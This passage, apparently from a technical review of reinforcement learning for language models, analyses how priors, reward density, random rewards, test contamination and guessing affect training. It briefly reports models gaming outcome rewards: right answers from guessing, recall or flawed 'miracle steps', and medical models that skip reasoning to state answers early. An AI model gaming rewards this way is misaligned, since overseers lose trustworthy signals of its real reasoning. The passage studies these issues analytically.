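Chance also affected results in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where language models learned to find short paths through a maze described in text. GRPO failed when the starting success rate was low and worked when it was high. At rates in between, the result depended on the random seed, much as in the game with the hammer. A single failed run at such a rate is therefore weak evidence that a model can't learn a task.

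Larger models can also fail to improve. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes training a 14-billion-parameter model on SWE-bench, a set of real bugs from software projects. The model fixed bugs so rarely that nearly every group of attempts contained only failures. Changes to the training recipe stopped the model from getting worse, but after 146 steps its average reward was about 0.18, slightly below its value at step 16.

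### What pre-training has to supply

The success rate before reinforcement learning comes mostly from pre-training, but cross-entropy, the usual measure of pre-training, can be a poor guide to it. Cross-entropy is the average negative log probability that a model gives to the tokens in its training text. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Coverage Principle* that coverage, particularly of rare, high-quality responses, is what matters for later training.

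They compare the model with a reference source of responses, such as the distribution of the training text itself. If π(y | x) is the reference's probability of a response y to a question x, and π̂(y | x) is the model's, the coverage profile is

Cov_N = P[ π(y | x) / π̂(y | x) ≥ N ]

where y comes from the reference. This is the share of the reference's responses that the model makes at least N times less likely, so a low value means good coverage. They prove that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling to succeed, a method in which the model writes N responses and a checker picks the best.

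A model can have better cross-entropy than another but worse coverage, as an invented example shows. Suppose model A gives every reference response half its proper probability and puts the other half on nonsense. Model B gets 99% of the responses almost exactly right but makes the remaining 1% a million times too unlikely. The average logarithm of π/π̂, which is the amount by which cross-entropy exceeds its minimum, is 0.69 for A and about 0.13 for B, so B has the better cross-entropy. But finding any given response takes only about twice as many samples from A as from the reference, while finding one of the remaining 1% takes a million times as many from B. Those responses might include the solutions to the hardest problems.

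In an experiment on finding paths in graphs, the average measure kept improving during training while coverage sometimes got worse. But *The Coverage Principle* proves that predicting the next token tends to produce good coverage of the training text, and that coverage can improve faster than cross-entropy. Good coverage helps only if successful responses are reasonably common in that text. If a tenth of the text's responses to a question are right, for example, a model with good coverage will find one in a moderate number of samples.

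The proof concerns best-of-N, which doesn't change the model's weights. For GRPO, Chen, Huang and colleagues say only that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary. Their caution makes sense because a model in training can build on its early successes, as happened in the runs with repeated problems.

*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) analyzes reinforcement learning directly, in a simplified setting. It defines a coverage coefficient, the largest ratio between the best allowed model's probability of a response and the base model's. This is roughly the number of responses that must be sampled from the base model to get a good one. The paper proves that any algorithm that searches by sampling needs at least about this many samples, up to a limit set by how far the trained model may move from the base model. A better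 algorithm can reduce the number of responses it has to score, but not the number it has to generate.

*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) gives a bound in the other direction. If the base model writes the right response with probability α, a variant of the usual training method succeeds within a number of steps proportional to 1/α, up to logarithmic factors. If the response is ten times rarer, the bound is roughly ten times larger, the same scaling as in the count of successful groups when successes are rare.

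### Changing the prior and the reward

Clay and colleagues tested the role of the prior in ordinary pre-trained models. Besides the two runs with Qwen2-7B and the film quotation, they trained three other Qwen models to produce it. They used a sparse reward, which pays only for the complete quotation, and a dense reward, which also pays for getting close. The table shows how often each unmodified model produced the quotation:

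| Model | Before training | After sparse reward | After dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | over 98% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

With the sparse reward, Qwen2-7B made no visible progress for about 40 steps and then improved rapidly. The models that started near 0.5% or below mostly failed. Size doesn't explain the failures, because Qwen3-8B is the largest of the four models and learned nothing. Clay and colleagues also raised the prior by fine-tuning each model on the quotation before reinforcement learning. Qwen2-1.5B then started at 7.96% and reached 92.5% with the same sparse reward. Without the fine-tuning, it had started at 0.31% and barely improved.

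The dense reward used edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn the response into the quotation. This gave a model something to learn from long before it produced the whole quotation. But a response with one wrong letter earns almost the full reward. When a model had already learned the quotation well, the sparse reward produced more exact matches.

On the AIME problem about integer pairs, the sparse reward raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's success rate from 3.92% to 10.2%, and the dense one raised it to 92.2%. After fine-tuning had raised the starting rate to 26.6%, the two rewards led to similar success rates, 85.9% and 86.7%.

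Clay and colleagues attribute the sparse reward's weak result to the rarity of complete solutions. Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen2-7B started from a slightly lower rate on the quotation and reached 99.9%. A proof-like chain can take many forms, and its steps must fit together, so rewarding one correct chain may raise the chance of another less than rewarding an exact copy of a sentence does. The measured gain is also uncertain, since it comes from 128 samples, with about 5 right answers before training and 13 after.

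The dense reward for the AIME problem relied heavily on people who knew the solution. A second language model, with 32 billion parameters, checked each response for five milestones, from setting up a factorization to subtracting the pair (0, 0) that both lines share. The milestones were worth 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25, with later steps worth more to encourage the model to continue. The right answer, 117, earned 1. The answer 118, which results from forgetting to subtract the shared pair, earned 0.6. Responses that went in circles or had no properly formatted answer lost points.

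Clay and colleagues conclude that a dense and accurate reward can teach behavior that the base model almost never shows. Their results at least partly support this for behavior that the base model shows a few tenths of a percent of the time. But in every experiment where the measured starting rate was 0.00%, the rate was still 0.00% after training with the dense reward.

One of these failures was partial. After fine-tuning had pushed Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct away from the answer 117, the dense reward still raised its average reward on the AIME problem to about 0.6. A response can earn exactly 0.6 by reaching all five milestones without giving the right answer, or by answering 118. The model may therefore have relearned most of the method while still avoiding 117.

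### When every attempt fails

A dense reward doesn't always provide partial credit. Some methods score a step by letting a model continue from that point several times and measuring how often it reaches the right answer. If every continuation fails, every step gets a score of zero.

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested this on star-shaped graphs. Ten branches of ten nodes each lead out from the center, and the model must find the path to a given endpoint. Their starting model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, never succeeded. Training it with an ordinary outcome reward did not help, and neither did two methods that score steps or one that encourages varied attempts. All four methods worked on small graphs with three branches of three nodes, which the model solved about 20% of the time before training.

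Prakash and Buvanesh also tried scoring the steps with a stronger model that could often solve the large graphs. Its scores differed between steps at least half of the time, but the model in training still failed and often repeated characters. They suspect that the stronger model worked too differently for its scores to be useful.

Adding easier problems to the training data was enough for the model to solve the task with an ordinary outcome reward. When half of the training graphs had five branches of five nodes, the model learned those first and eventually solved the large ones too. But the easier problems had to require the same skill. Adding graphs with two branches did not help on the large graphs, because the model learned to explore only two branches before answering. Graphs with five branches of two nodes did not help either, since the model learned to look up a connection and never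 needed to go back and try another branch.

Partial credit is also possible for programs, which can pass some tests and fail others. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) invented a small programming language based on an old puzzle game, so that pre-training couldn't have included solutions. On one family of puzzles, Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of 100 test problems, with 128 attempts at each.

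Rewarding only complete solutions left the model's success rate at zero. Rewarding the share of tests passed helped at first, but progress stopped after about 100 steps and almost no programs passed every test. The researchers succeeded by combining the two, starting with partial credit as a warm-up and then rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 steps the model succeeded less than 1% of the time, and then its success rate rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

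Sun and colleagues present this as evidence that reinforcement learning can discover procedures the original model couldn't carry out. But the long flat period would also be expected if rare successes were accumulating. Each step used 48 groups of 16 responses, so 450 steps contained 21,600 groups. A success rate of 0.01% per response would have produced about 35 groups containing a success. The actual rate during that period isn't known precisely, and the threshold from the toy world may not apply, but a run can produce enough successes to learn from while its curve still looks flat at zero.

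### Why training needs short problems

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proves that short problems can be essential even when right answers are common. In its task, a list of connections describes two separate chains of n points each. The model starts at one of the points and must name the last point of the same chain. It writes one point after another until it reaches the end of either chain, and earns a reward only if that end is the right one.

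The efficient method is to follow the connections forward. A model that wanders instead may go backwards or jump to the other chain, but it still stops at one of two ends, so it is right about half the time. Nearly every group would then contain a right answer, and judging by the number of successful groups, we would expect fast learning.

Many of these right answers provide no information about the steps before them. After a jump of two or more places along the chains, the model is equally likely to finish at either end, whatever it did earlier. Only responses without such a jump help training distinguish forward steps from bad ones, so the useful part of the reward shrinks exponentially with the length of the problem. If each step has a 10% chance of a jump, 73% of responses with three steps contain no jumps, but only 0.5% of those with 50 steps do.

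Ran-Milo and colleagues turn this into two theorems:

- With enough short problems, training succeeds. If a share c of the training problems start within a fixed number of steps of the end, the model learns to step forward with probability at least 1 − ε, wherever it starts. The training time required grows no faster than n²/(cε²). The proof also assumes that the other problems are all long, with none of medium length, but this wasn't necessary in experiments.
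- Without short problems, training gets almost nowhere. If every training problem starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain away from the end, the model's responses remain nearly the same as before training for a time that grows exponentially with n.

The first theorem also depends on the prior, because it assumes that pre-training has already made a forward step somewhat more likely than a backward one. The mathematics covers only a one-layer network with simplified attention and idealized training, but the same pattern appeared in experiments that relaxed most of these assumptions.

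In a related task, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct had to calculate one variable from a set of equations in which variables depended on one another. Training only on problems of difficulty 15 led to 52.9% accuracy on new problems of that difficulty. Training on an even mixture of difficulties from 1 to 15 led to 96.2%. A mixture from 1 to 10 led to 91.6%, although it included no problems as hard as those in the test.

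More variety in the mixture could explain some of the difference, so Ran-Milo and colleagues ran a further experiment in which they fixed the number of difficulty levels, the share of the hardest problems and the amount of training. Including easy problems still helped substantially. But training on very easy problems alone failed on the hard ones, and the researchers don't yet know the smallest mixture that would work.

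## Random rewards that raised Qwen's scores

In the experiments so far, the reward depended on what the model wrote. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) instead gave each response a reward of 1 or 0 at random, with equal probability. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialized in mathematics. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points.

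The coin toss was one of five rewards that they compared:

| Reward | What earns a 1 | Change on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | The right final answer | +29.1 |
| Majority vote | The most common of 64 answers from the untrained model | +27.1 |
| Wrong answer | The most common answer, on questions where it is wrong | +24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss | +21.4 |
| Format | Any answer inside the box that the instructions ask for | +13.8 |

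Random rewards raised Qwen's accuracy on AIME 2024 by 10.2 points, while rewarding correct answers raised it by 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models' training data, rewarding correct answers had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points. Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse.

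### How a coin toss can move a model

Even when most responses are right, their number alone does not lead random rewards to favor them. The advantages in a GRPO group add up to zero. As Shao and colleagues point out, if most of the rewarded responses are right, then most of the penalized ones are right too. Any frequent behavior likewise gets more rewards than a rare one, but also more penalties.

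The updates from random rewards cancel only on average. In a single group of responses, the rewarded ones may by chance share a pattern that the others lack, and the update then strengthens that pattern. Training with random rewards is therefore a random walk that can make the model better or worse.

Clipping, which stops GRPO from changing a token's probability too far at once, could give the random walk a direction. Shao and colleagues made eight updates with each batch of 1,024 sampled responses. Once a token's probability had risen by more than 20% since sampling, GRPO no longer applied rewards to that token, and once it had fallen by more than 20%, GRPO no longer applied penalties.

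- A token that starts at 0.85 would have to pass 1.02 before GRPO ignored a reward, which is impossible. But GRPO does ignore penalties once the probability falls below 0.68, so the token tends to gain.
- A token that starts at 0.02 reaches its limits at 0.016 and 0.024. A small rise is enough for GRPO to stop counting rewards, so a rare token can't gain much from one batch.

On this account, clipping strengthens whatever the model already tends to write, which raises accuracy if those tendencies lead to correct answers. The probability of a reward matters little unless it is zero. Accuracy also rose when each response had a 0.001 probability of being rewarded, although only about 1.6% of groups of 16 responses would then contain a reward. When the probability was zero, nothing changed.

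Shao and colleagues found no reliable improvement when they disabled clipping, though a few runs improved by chance. Two of their three ways of disabling it also cut the number of updates to an eighth, so those models had less opportunity to change.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, used similar settings and got almost the opposite result. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. Clipping affected about 0.1% of tokens, and they calculated that its contribution was at least 17 times smaller than that of the unclipped updates.

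The calculation doesn't quite rule out clipping, because the unclipped updates have no preferred direction. In a simple random walk, a push 17 times smaller than the noise in each update, but always in the same direction, matches the accumulated noise after 17², or about 290, updates. The improvement without clipping is better evidence that something else is involved.

### A habit of reasoning in code

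Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python in 65.0% of its responses to MATH-500, although it could not run the code and made up the output. Asked for the distance between (2, −6) and (−4, 3), it wrote a short program, predicted that the program would print 10.816653826391969, and correctly answered 3√13. Its responses were correct 60.9% of the time when they contained code and 28.0% of the time when they did not.

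Under random rewards, the share of responses with code rose to 95.6%. If the accuracies with and without code had stayed the same, this shift would have raised the overall score from 49.4% to about 59.5%, an increase roughly half the size of the measured gain.

Shao and colleagues also changed the habit directly by making the untrained model begin every response with "Let's solve this using Python". This raised its accuracy by 15 points, to 64.4%. The same opening reduced the accuracy of the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1-8B from 36.8% to 15.2%. This contrast supports the idea that random rewards help only if the model's existing habits are useful.

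But code use can't fully explain the gains. When the researchers rewarded only responses without Python, the format reward stopped helping, while the wrong-answer reward still produced its full gain on MATH-500. They suggest that training suppressed other unhelpful patterns, such as repetition. With correct answers as the reward, code use first rose and then fell as the model got better at reasoning in ordinary prose.

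A low starting score also exaggerates the gain. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that the official chat template, the standard text placed around a user's question, sharply lowered the scores of Qwen's base models. They argue that much of the apparent gain only brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B back to its score without the template. Shao and colleagues found that adding meaningless placeholder text to the prompt could raise the model's score considerably without further training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu include *Spurious Rewards* in a critique of papers whose reported scores differ from official or standardized ones.

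### Test problems in the training data

Wu and colleagues suspected that Qwen had been trained on the test problems. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama 3.1-8B the first 60% of the text of each MATH-500 problem and had them continue it. Qwen reproduced the rest exactly for 54.60% of the problems, and Llama for 3.80%. Qwen also answered 53.6% of these incomplete problems correctly, compared with 2.4% for Llama.

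In one example, researchers gave the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B only the start of a question, "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". The model continued exactly as in the original, with "it true that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power?", although nobody could infer the rest of the question from those opening words. It then reasoned to the correct answer, 7.

On LiveMathBench, a newer test, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed none of the problems and answered 2.0% of them. Qwen's training data therefore almost certainly contained many MATH-500 problems, which is known as contamination. The AIME results also fit this explanation. Given 60% of each problem's text, the model could complete 20% of the 2024 problems but none of the 2025 problems, and random rewards helped much more on the 2024 test.

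To remove any help from memory, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems at random, with fractions, squares and cubes. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems and tested it on 300 others. Since the answers often had many decimals, the reward for correctness gave partial credit:

reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

Here, a is the model's answer, b is the correct answer, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the correct answer is 100, an answer of 99.9 receives a reward of about 0.95.

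This reward produced steady improvement. Random rewards produced small, unstable gains on problems with five operations, and these largely disappeared on problems with ten. Rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model's performance.

Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination, not strong mathematical ability, caused the gains on MATH-500. Ruling out ability goes too far, because long calculations with awkward decimals differ from competition problems in more than their novelty. A model can be strong on one and weak on the other, and the same habit may not help with both.

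### Looking for memory inside the model

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for signs of recall in the network itself. They measured perplexity, which is lower for text the model assigns a higher probability, as Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on wrong answers. On MATH-500, the perplexity of the right answers fell while that of the full text rose. In Llama and OLMo, both rose. Qwen apparently got better at producing these answers while getting worse at predicting text in general.

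Yan and colleagues then copied internal activations from the trained model into the base model, layer by layer, and measured how much of the accuracy gain this reproduced. The effect remained strong up to layers 18–20 and dropped sharply at layer 21. Llama showed no similar pattern. They conclude that layers 18–20 trigger recall of a stored answer and that later layers adapt to it. They could also strengthen or weaken the effect by scaling the activity of certain neurons.

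However, they counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. A question the model newly solved by writing code would also count, so the mechanism they found may not be only for recall.

Memory alone also does not easily explain the results on Minerva, the set of university-level questions. Yan and colleagues report that Minerva and MATH-500 showed the largest changes under these rewards. Yet when Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B 60% of the text of Minerva's problems, it could complete only 0.37% of them. The model may remember some of them in another wording, but the usual sign of contamination is almost absent. On LiveMathBench, accuracy rose slightly, and the same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random. Yan and colleagues attribute this to better formatting and to abilities the model already had.

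### Do random rewards favor strong models?

Chen and colleagues propose instead that random rewards help models that are already good at the training problems. They trained a version of Llama 3.1-8B distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Without clipping, its MATH-500 accuracy rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before training became unstable and the score collapsed. It also improved with clipping. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B didn't make similar gains, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B made no meaningful progress when trained on harder problems from past AIMEs.

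These results show that the effect isn't unique to Qwen, but they don't rule out memorization. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that both the distilled model's base and its teacher show contamination on MATH-500. The distilled model also writes long chains of thought, so some of its gain may come from learning to finish within the 8,192-token limit.

Chen and colleagues' mathematical argument has a gap. If c of the G responses in a group are right, a correct reward puts the right responses ahead of the group's mean by a total of c(G − c)/G. They define the damage from random rewards as the part of this lead that is lost, and they prove that the average damage is also c(G − c)/G. In a group of 16, both are 4 when eight responses are right and 1.75 when fourteen are.

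The average damage therefore equals the entire lead, so random rewards give right responses no advantage on average, however strong the model is. The damage is also 1.75 when only two responses are right. The formula helps explain why training fluctuates less when a model is nearly always right, but not why its accuracy should rise.

### The same coin tosses for two models

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, separated the effect of the model from that of its responses. They took two saved versions of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of general pre-training and one from slightly later, after 5 billion tokens of more carefully selected and task-focused text. Both versions then trained on identical stored responses with identical random rewards. The table shows accuracy on synthetic arithmetic problems, with 16 runs in each row:

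| Source of the responses | Version trained | Before | Best run | Mean gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier | 2.5% | 9.5% | +0.6 |
| Earlier version | Later | 13.5% | 80.0% | +4.5 |
| Later version | Earlier | 2.5% | 14.0% | +2.9 |
| Later version | Later | 13.5% | 57.0% | +13.7 |

The later version gained more from the same responses, so the number of right answers that happened to earn a reward can't explain the difference. Memory of leaked test problems can't easily explain it either, because the problems were synthetic. The model also wasn't strong at the task, with an accuracy of 13.5%. The extra training had apparently left it with abilities it rarely used but a few lucky updates could bring out.

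The best runs gained far more than was typical. The run that reached 80.0% gained 66.5 points, which accounts for about 4.2 of the 4.5 points in its group's mean gain. The other 15 runs gained about 0.4 points on average. Identifying the best run also requires the correct answers, which the training didn't use.

In a second experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept an instruction to solve the math problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a marked line. The best of 32 runs raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they also removed the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Random tokens have no right answer, so the gain can't have come from reinforcing right answers. The updates must have strengthened a general way of responding to math instructions.

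### Narrow and broad prompts

If random rewards work by strengthening habits, the choice of training prompts should matter. Clay and colleagues tested this with random rewards between 0 and 1. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on either 100 math problems or 10,000 varied prompts from real chatbot conversations. They also trained OLMo 3, which doesn't respond to random rewards as Qwen does, on either 100 math problems or 10,000 mixed prompts.

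They report that training on a narrow set of prompts can improve performance in that area if the model already gives the right answers a high probability. Training on a broad set makes the model's output more random and damages its abilities. They attribute this to narrow training reinforcing the same few behaviors, while broad training rewards many unrelated ones. But the narrow sets were also 100 times smaller, so the model would see each prompt far more often in a run of the same length. Comparing training on 100 math problems with training on 100 varied prompts would separate the effect of narrowness from that of repetition.

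### Random rewards as a control

These explanations are compatible. For example, Qwen may have memorized solutions that contained Python, and clipping could strengthen both memorized answers and a habit of writing code. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, describes the question as open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping.

Whichever explanation is right, a higher score after training does not show that the reward verified the answers, let alone the reasoning. Rewarding correct answers raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 29.1 points, and someone who had run only that experiment might have credited the whole gain to checking the answers. But random rewards, which checked nothing, raised the score by 21.4 points.

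Shao and colleagues therefore recommend comparing any new reward with random and format rewards, and testing it on several families of models.

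## Right answers reached by guessing or recall

An outcome reward checks only the final answer, which a model can get right by guessing or by remembering it from pre-training.

### How often blind guesses succeed

If a question has n possible answers, a blind guess is right with probability 1/n, so the probability that at least one of k blind guesses is right (pass@k) is 1 − (1 − 1/n)^k. AIME answers are integers from 0 to 999, so n is 1,000.

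| Possible answers | 8 guesses | 16 guesses | 1,024 guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (true or false) | 99.6% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 4 | 90% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 57% | 81% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 (AIME) | 0.8% | 1.6% | 64% |

If 16 responses to a four-option question are all blind guesses, four are right on average. When four are right, GRPO gives each of them an advantage of +1.73, the same as if those four had solved the problem. If the guesses don't depend on the reasoning before them, the rewarded chains of reasoning are no better on average than the others, and a model that skips the reasoning earns the same average reward.

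Luck hardly matters on AIME with eight attempts per question, but it does with 1,024. Guessing at random 1,024 times per question would solve about 19 of the 30 questions. In the comparison by Yue and colleagues, the base model with 7 billion parameters solved 23. The model wrote chains of reasoning rather than picking numbers at random, so its score may not be due to luck, but the score alone isn't enough to rule that out.

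*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) describes a test set whose answers take only 30 different values. With 8,192 attempts, the base model got every question right at least once, but blind guessing would need only a few hundred attempts to do the same. *INFUSER* (2026), a paper on models that improve through their own training data, leaves pure multiple-choice tests out of its pass@k curves because guessing can also find their answers given enough attempts.

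### Why models guess better than chance

A model rarely guesses at random, because the question rules out many answers. The answer format can help too. AIME turns fractions into integers by asking for the numerator plus the denominator, so different fractions can share an answer. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reasoning chain that arrived at a probability of 9/20 instead of the correct 7/22, but both fractions give 29.

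For multiple-choice questions, Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, write the chance g that a flawed chain ends in the right option as

g = (1 − λ)s + λ/n

Here λ is the weight of random guessing, n is the number of options, and s is how often the model, when not guessing randomly, picks the right option despite flawed reasoning. With four options, λ = 0.5 and s = 0.6, g is 42.5%, well above the 25% expected from blind guessing. The value of s is high when the wrong options are easy to rule out.

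The share of right answers that are false positives also depends on how often the model reasons soundly. If a share c of responses have sound chains, and these always end in the right answer, then

share of false positives among right answers = (1 − c)g / (c + (1 − c)g)

| Sound chains (c) | g = 25%, four options | g = 5%, an informed guess | g = 0.1%, a blind guess on AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 4.8% | 0.1% |
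| 10% | 69% | 31% | 0.9% |
| 1% | 96% | 83% | 9% |

On hard questions, a model that is only modestly good at guessing can still get most of its right answers by guessing. A rare correct answer also receives the largest advantage on these questions.

Some kinds of answer are much harder to guess. A long algebraic expression has many parts that must all be right, although a short one such as 2n − 2 may be among the first things a model tries. Independent guesses at a program's outputs on 20 tests would all be right only about once in a million attempts, even if each test had only two possible outputs. A proof has no short result to guess, because the steps are the answer.

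*ContextRL* (Lu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes the verifier's uncertainty as the conditional entropy H(C | T), where C is whether a response is correct, including its reasoning, and T is what the verifier sees. If this entropy is above zero, even the best possible verifier will make mistakes. If a sixth of right answers have wrong reasoning, a verifier that sees only that an answer is right has 0.65 bits of uncertainty about C, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss.

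This limit applies strictly to a program that compares final answers. A judge that reads the whole chain of reasoning has the evidence, so it is limited instead by its skill at evaluating that evidence.

### Removing questions that are easy to guess

In January 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot AI described how it kept guessable questions out of the training of its model Kimi k1.5. It excluded multiple-choice, true/false and proof questions. It also had a model guess answers without writing a chain of thought, and removed a question if any of eight guesses was right.

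A filter that removes a question if any of eight guesses is correct reliably screens out only the most guessable questions. If a model guesses the right answer 25% of the time, the filter has a 90% chance of removing the question. At a guess rate of 5%, that chance falls to 34%, yet 56% of training groups of 16 responses would contain a correct guess.

The filter also misses lucky answers that depend on a chain of reasoning. A model might narrow a problem down to two cases and guess between them, or make two errors that cancel. It would fail the guessing test on such a question but could still earn a reward for unsound reasoning.

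However, a model that gives a right answer without a chain of thought isn't always guessing. It may be able to work out 17 × 6 without writing anything down. The filter removes such easy questions along with the guessable ones, even though Ran-Milo and colleagues proved that, for their task, easy problems can be essential for learning to solve long ones. Excluding proofs removes the questions that are hardest to guess, but a program can't grade proofs by comparing a short answer.

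### Keeping the multiple-choice options

Many subjects have large collections of multiple-choice questions, so discarding them all is expensive. According to Guo and colleagues, the developers of Kimi k1.5 and of another Chinese model, Seed-Thinking-v1.5, dropped such questions or made them open-ended. To find out whether this helps, they applied GRPO to two instruction-tuned models, using about 10,000 medical exam questions in several versions. The table shows average accuracy on five medical tests, in percent:

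| Training questions | Qwen2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before GRPO) | 39.39 | 48.63 |
| Original, with four options | 40.89 | 49.45 |
| Options removed | 40.83 | 50.46 |
| Options removed, unsuitable questions dropped | 40.89 | 50.91 |
| Rewritten by a model as open questions | 40.36 | 50.49 |
| Four options, with more tempting wrong ones | 42.62 | 51.90 |

Removing the options made no real difference for Qwen and helped Llama by 1 to 1.5 points. Improving the wrong options helped both models more. But four of the five tests were multiple-choice, which favors models trained in that format.

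To improve the wrong options, the researchers sampled answers from the model they were about to train and counted how often it chose each one. Over seven rounds, they replaced options that it rarely chose with ones that it chose more often. They had to discard some candidates that were correct answers under another name, such as thiamine for vitamin B1.

Another experiment kept the chance of a blind guess fixed by giving each training question the right answer and one wrong option. The test questions had ten options. Qwen2-7B scored 39.87% after training with the least tempting wrong option and 46.98% with the most tempting one. Llama scored 49.36% and 53.22%, respectively. With the least tempting options, both models quickly learned to answer many questions correctly every time and wrote shorter responses. *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (2025) describes models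 trained on medical questions that took the same shortcut, giving the answer early and leaving out detailed reasoning.

Guo and colleagues also measured how often a correct answer followed flawed reasoning, using a language model to judge the reasoning and people to check its judgments. The rate fell from 24.1% with two answer options to 9.5% with ten. If all these correct answers had been blind guesses and the share of flawed chains had stayed the same, the rate would have fallen by a factor of five, to about 4.8%. The smaller drop suggests that many of these answers came from partial knowledge or from wrong options that were easy to eliminate.

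### Six ways to be right for the wrong reason

Mang and colleagues studied false positives in mathematics, where most answers are open-ended. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with an outcome reward and collected four responses to each of 170 questions from AIME 2024 and three other benchmarks. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from Google, drafted a list of ways in which flawed reasoning had led to right answers. Four annotators then checked the responses and helped to refine the list:

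| Type | What goes wrong | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected operational preconditions | The chain divides by x without checking that x isn't zero, and in this problem it isn't | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | An invalid method happens to give the right number, as when someone cancels the sixes in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralization | The chain tests a few cases and declares a rule, which happens to be true | 21 |
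| Miracle steps | The chain breaks down, and the right result then appears without a derivation | 21 |
| Unverified assumptions | The chain assumes without proof that a triangle is equilateral, and the largest one is | 18 |
| Outcome irrelevance | An error doesn't affect the result, such as finding −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

Some of these flaws are much more serious than others. A teacher might take off one mark for a missing check on x, but wouldn't accept a solution that rests on coincidence or has no derivation. Numerical coincidences and miracle steps together make up 43 of the 131 cases.

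One numerical coincidence occurs in a problem that repeats three steps: reflect a point in the x-axis, move it up by 2, and reflect it in the y-axis. After six rounds the point is at (−7, −1), and the task is to find where it started.

1. One round takes (x, y) to (−x, 2 − y). A second round takes it back to (x, y). After any even number of rounds, the point is where it began, so the answer is (−7, −1).
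2. The model instead undid the three steps one at a time and counted each as a whole round. It went from (−7, −1) to (7, −1), (7, −3) and (7, 3), and believed that it had gone back three rounds.
3. Three more steps took it to (−7, 3), (−7, 1) and (−7, −1), which it gave as the starting point.

The model undid two rounds instead of six. Its answer was right only because the point returns to the same place every two rounds, a fact that appears nowhere in its chain of thought.

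One response to the AIME question about what 900 residents own contained a miracle step. It set up an equation that amounts to 2,024 − 437 − 2 × 234 − 3x = 3,600 and found x = −827, but the next line gave the correct answer, x = 73. The equation gives 73 if the right-hand side is corrected to 900, but the response never made that correction.

### Finding the answer without a chain

Mang and colleagues investigated where the right answers in miracle steps come from by having the model give only a final answer. They collected 64 candidate answers per problem with beam search, which keeps the most probable partial texts as it generates. The candidates included the right answer for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. The rate was 83% for problems with miracle steps and 63% for problems with other kinds of false positive.

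On AIME, 64 different blind guesses would include the right answer only 6.4% of the time. The model clearly has some access to answers without writing out its reasoning, and an outcome reward would reinforce a response that used that access.

Mang and colleagues argue that memory of the pre-training data is a significant source of these answers. They give three reasons for doubting the alternatives:

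- The problems are too hard to solve without a chain, since even with one the model succeeds on fewer than 20% of first attempts.
- The answers are too varied to guess. AIME has 1,000 possible answers, and OlympiadBench includes expressions, intervals and functions.
- Rules of thumb should work much less well on OlympiadBench than on AIME, but the probe's success rates were comparable.

Recall is a plausible explanation, because Wu and colleagues found strong signs that earlier Qwen models had memorized problems from MATH-500. But the case against informed guessing is weak. The first argument compares one attempt with 64, and a guesser who is right only 2% of the time has a 73% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 independent attempts.

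The second argument is based on the number of possible answers, but a guesser needs to consider only the plausible ones. Mang and colleagues list some of the candidates for three AIME problems, and the lists look much more like informed guesses than memories. In one problem, a triangle's circumradius is 13, and the answer is the product of two sides, 468. Of the 13 candidates listed, 12 are multiples of 13. There are 76 positive multiples of 13 below 1,000, so 64 different guesses chosen at random from them would include the answer 84% of the time.

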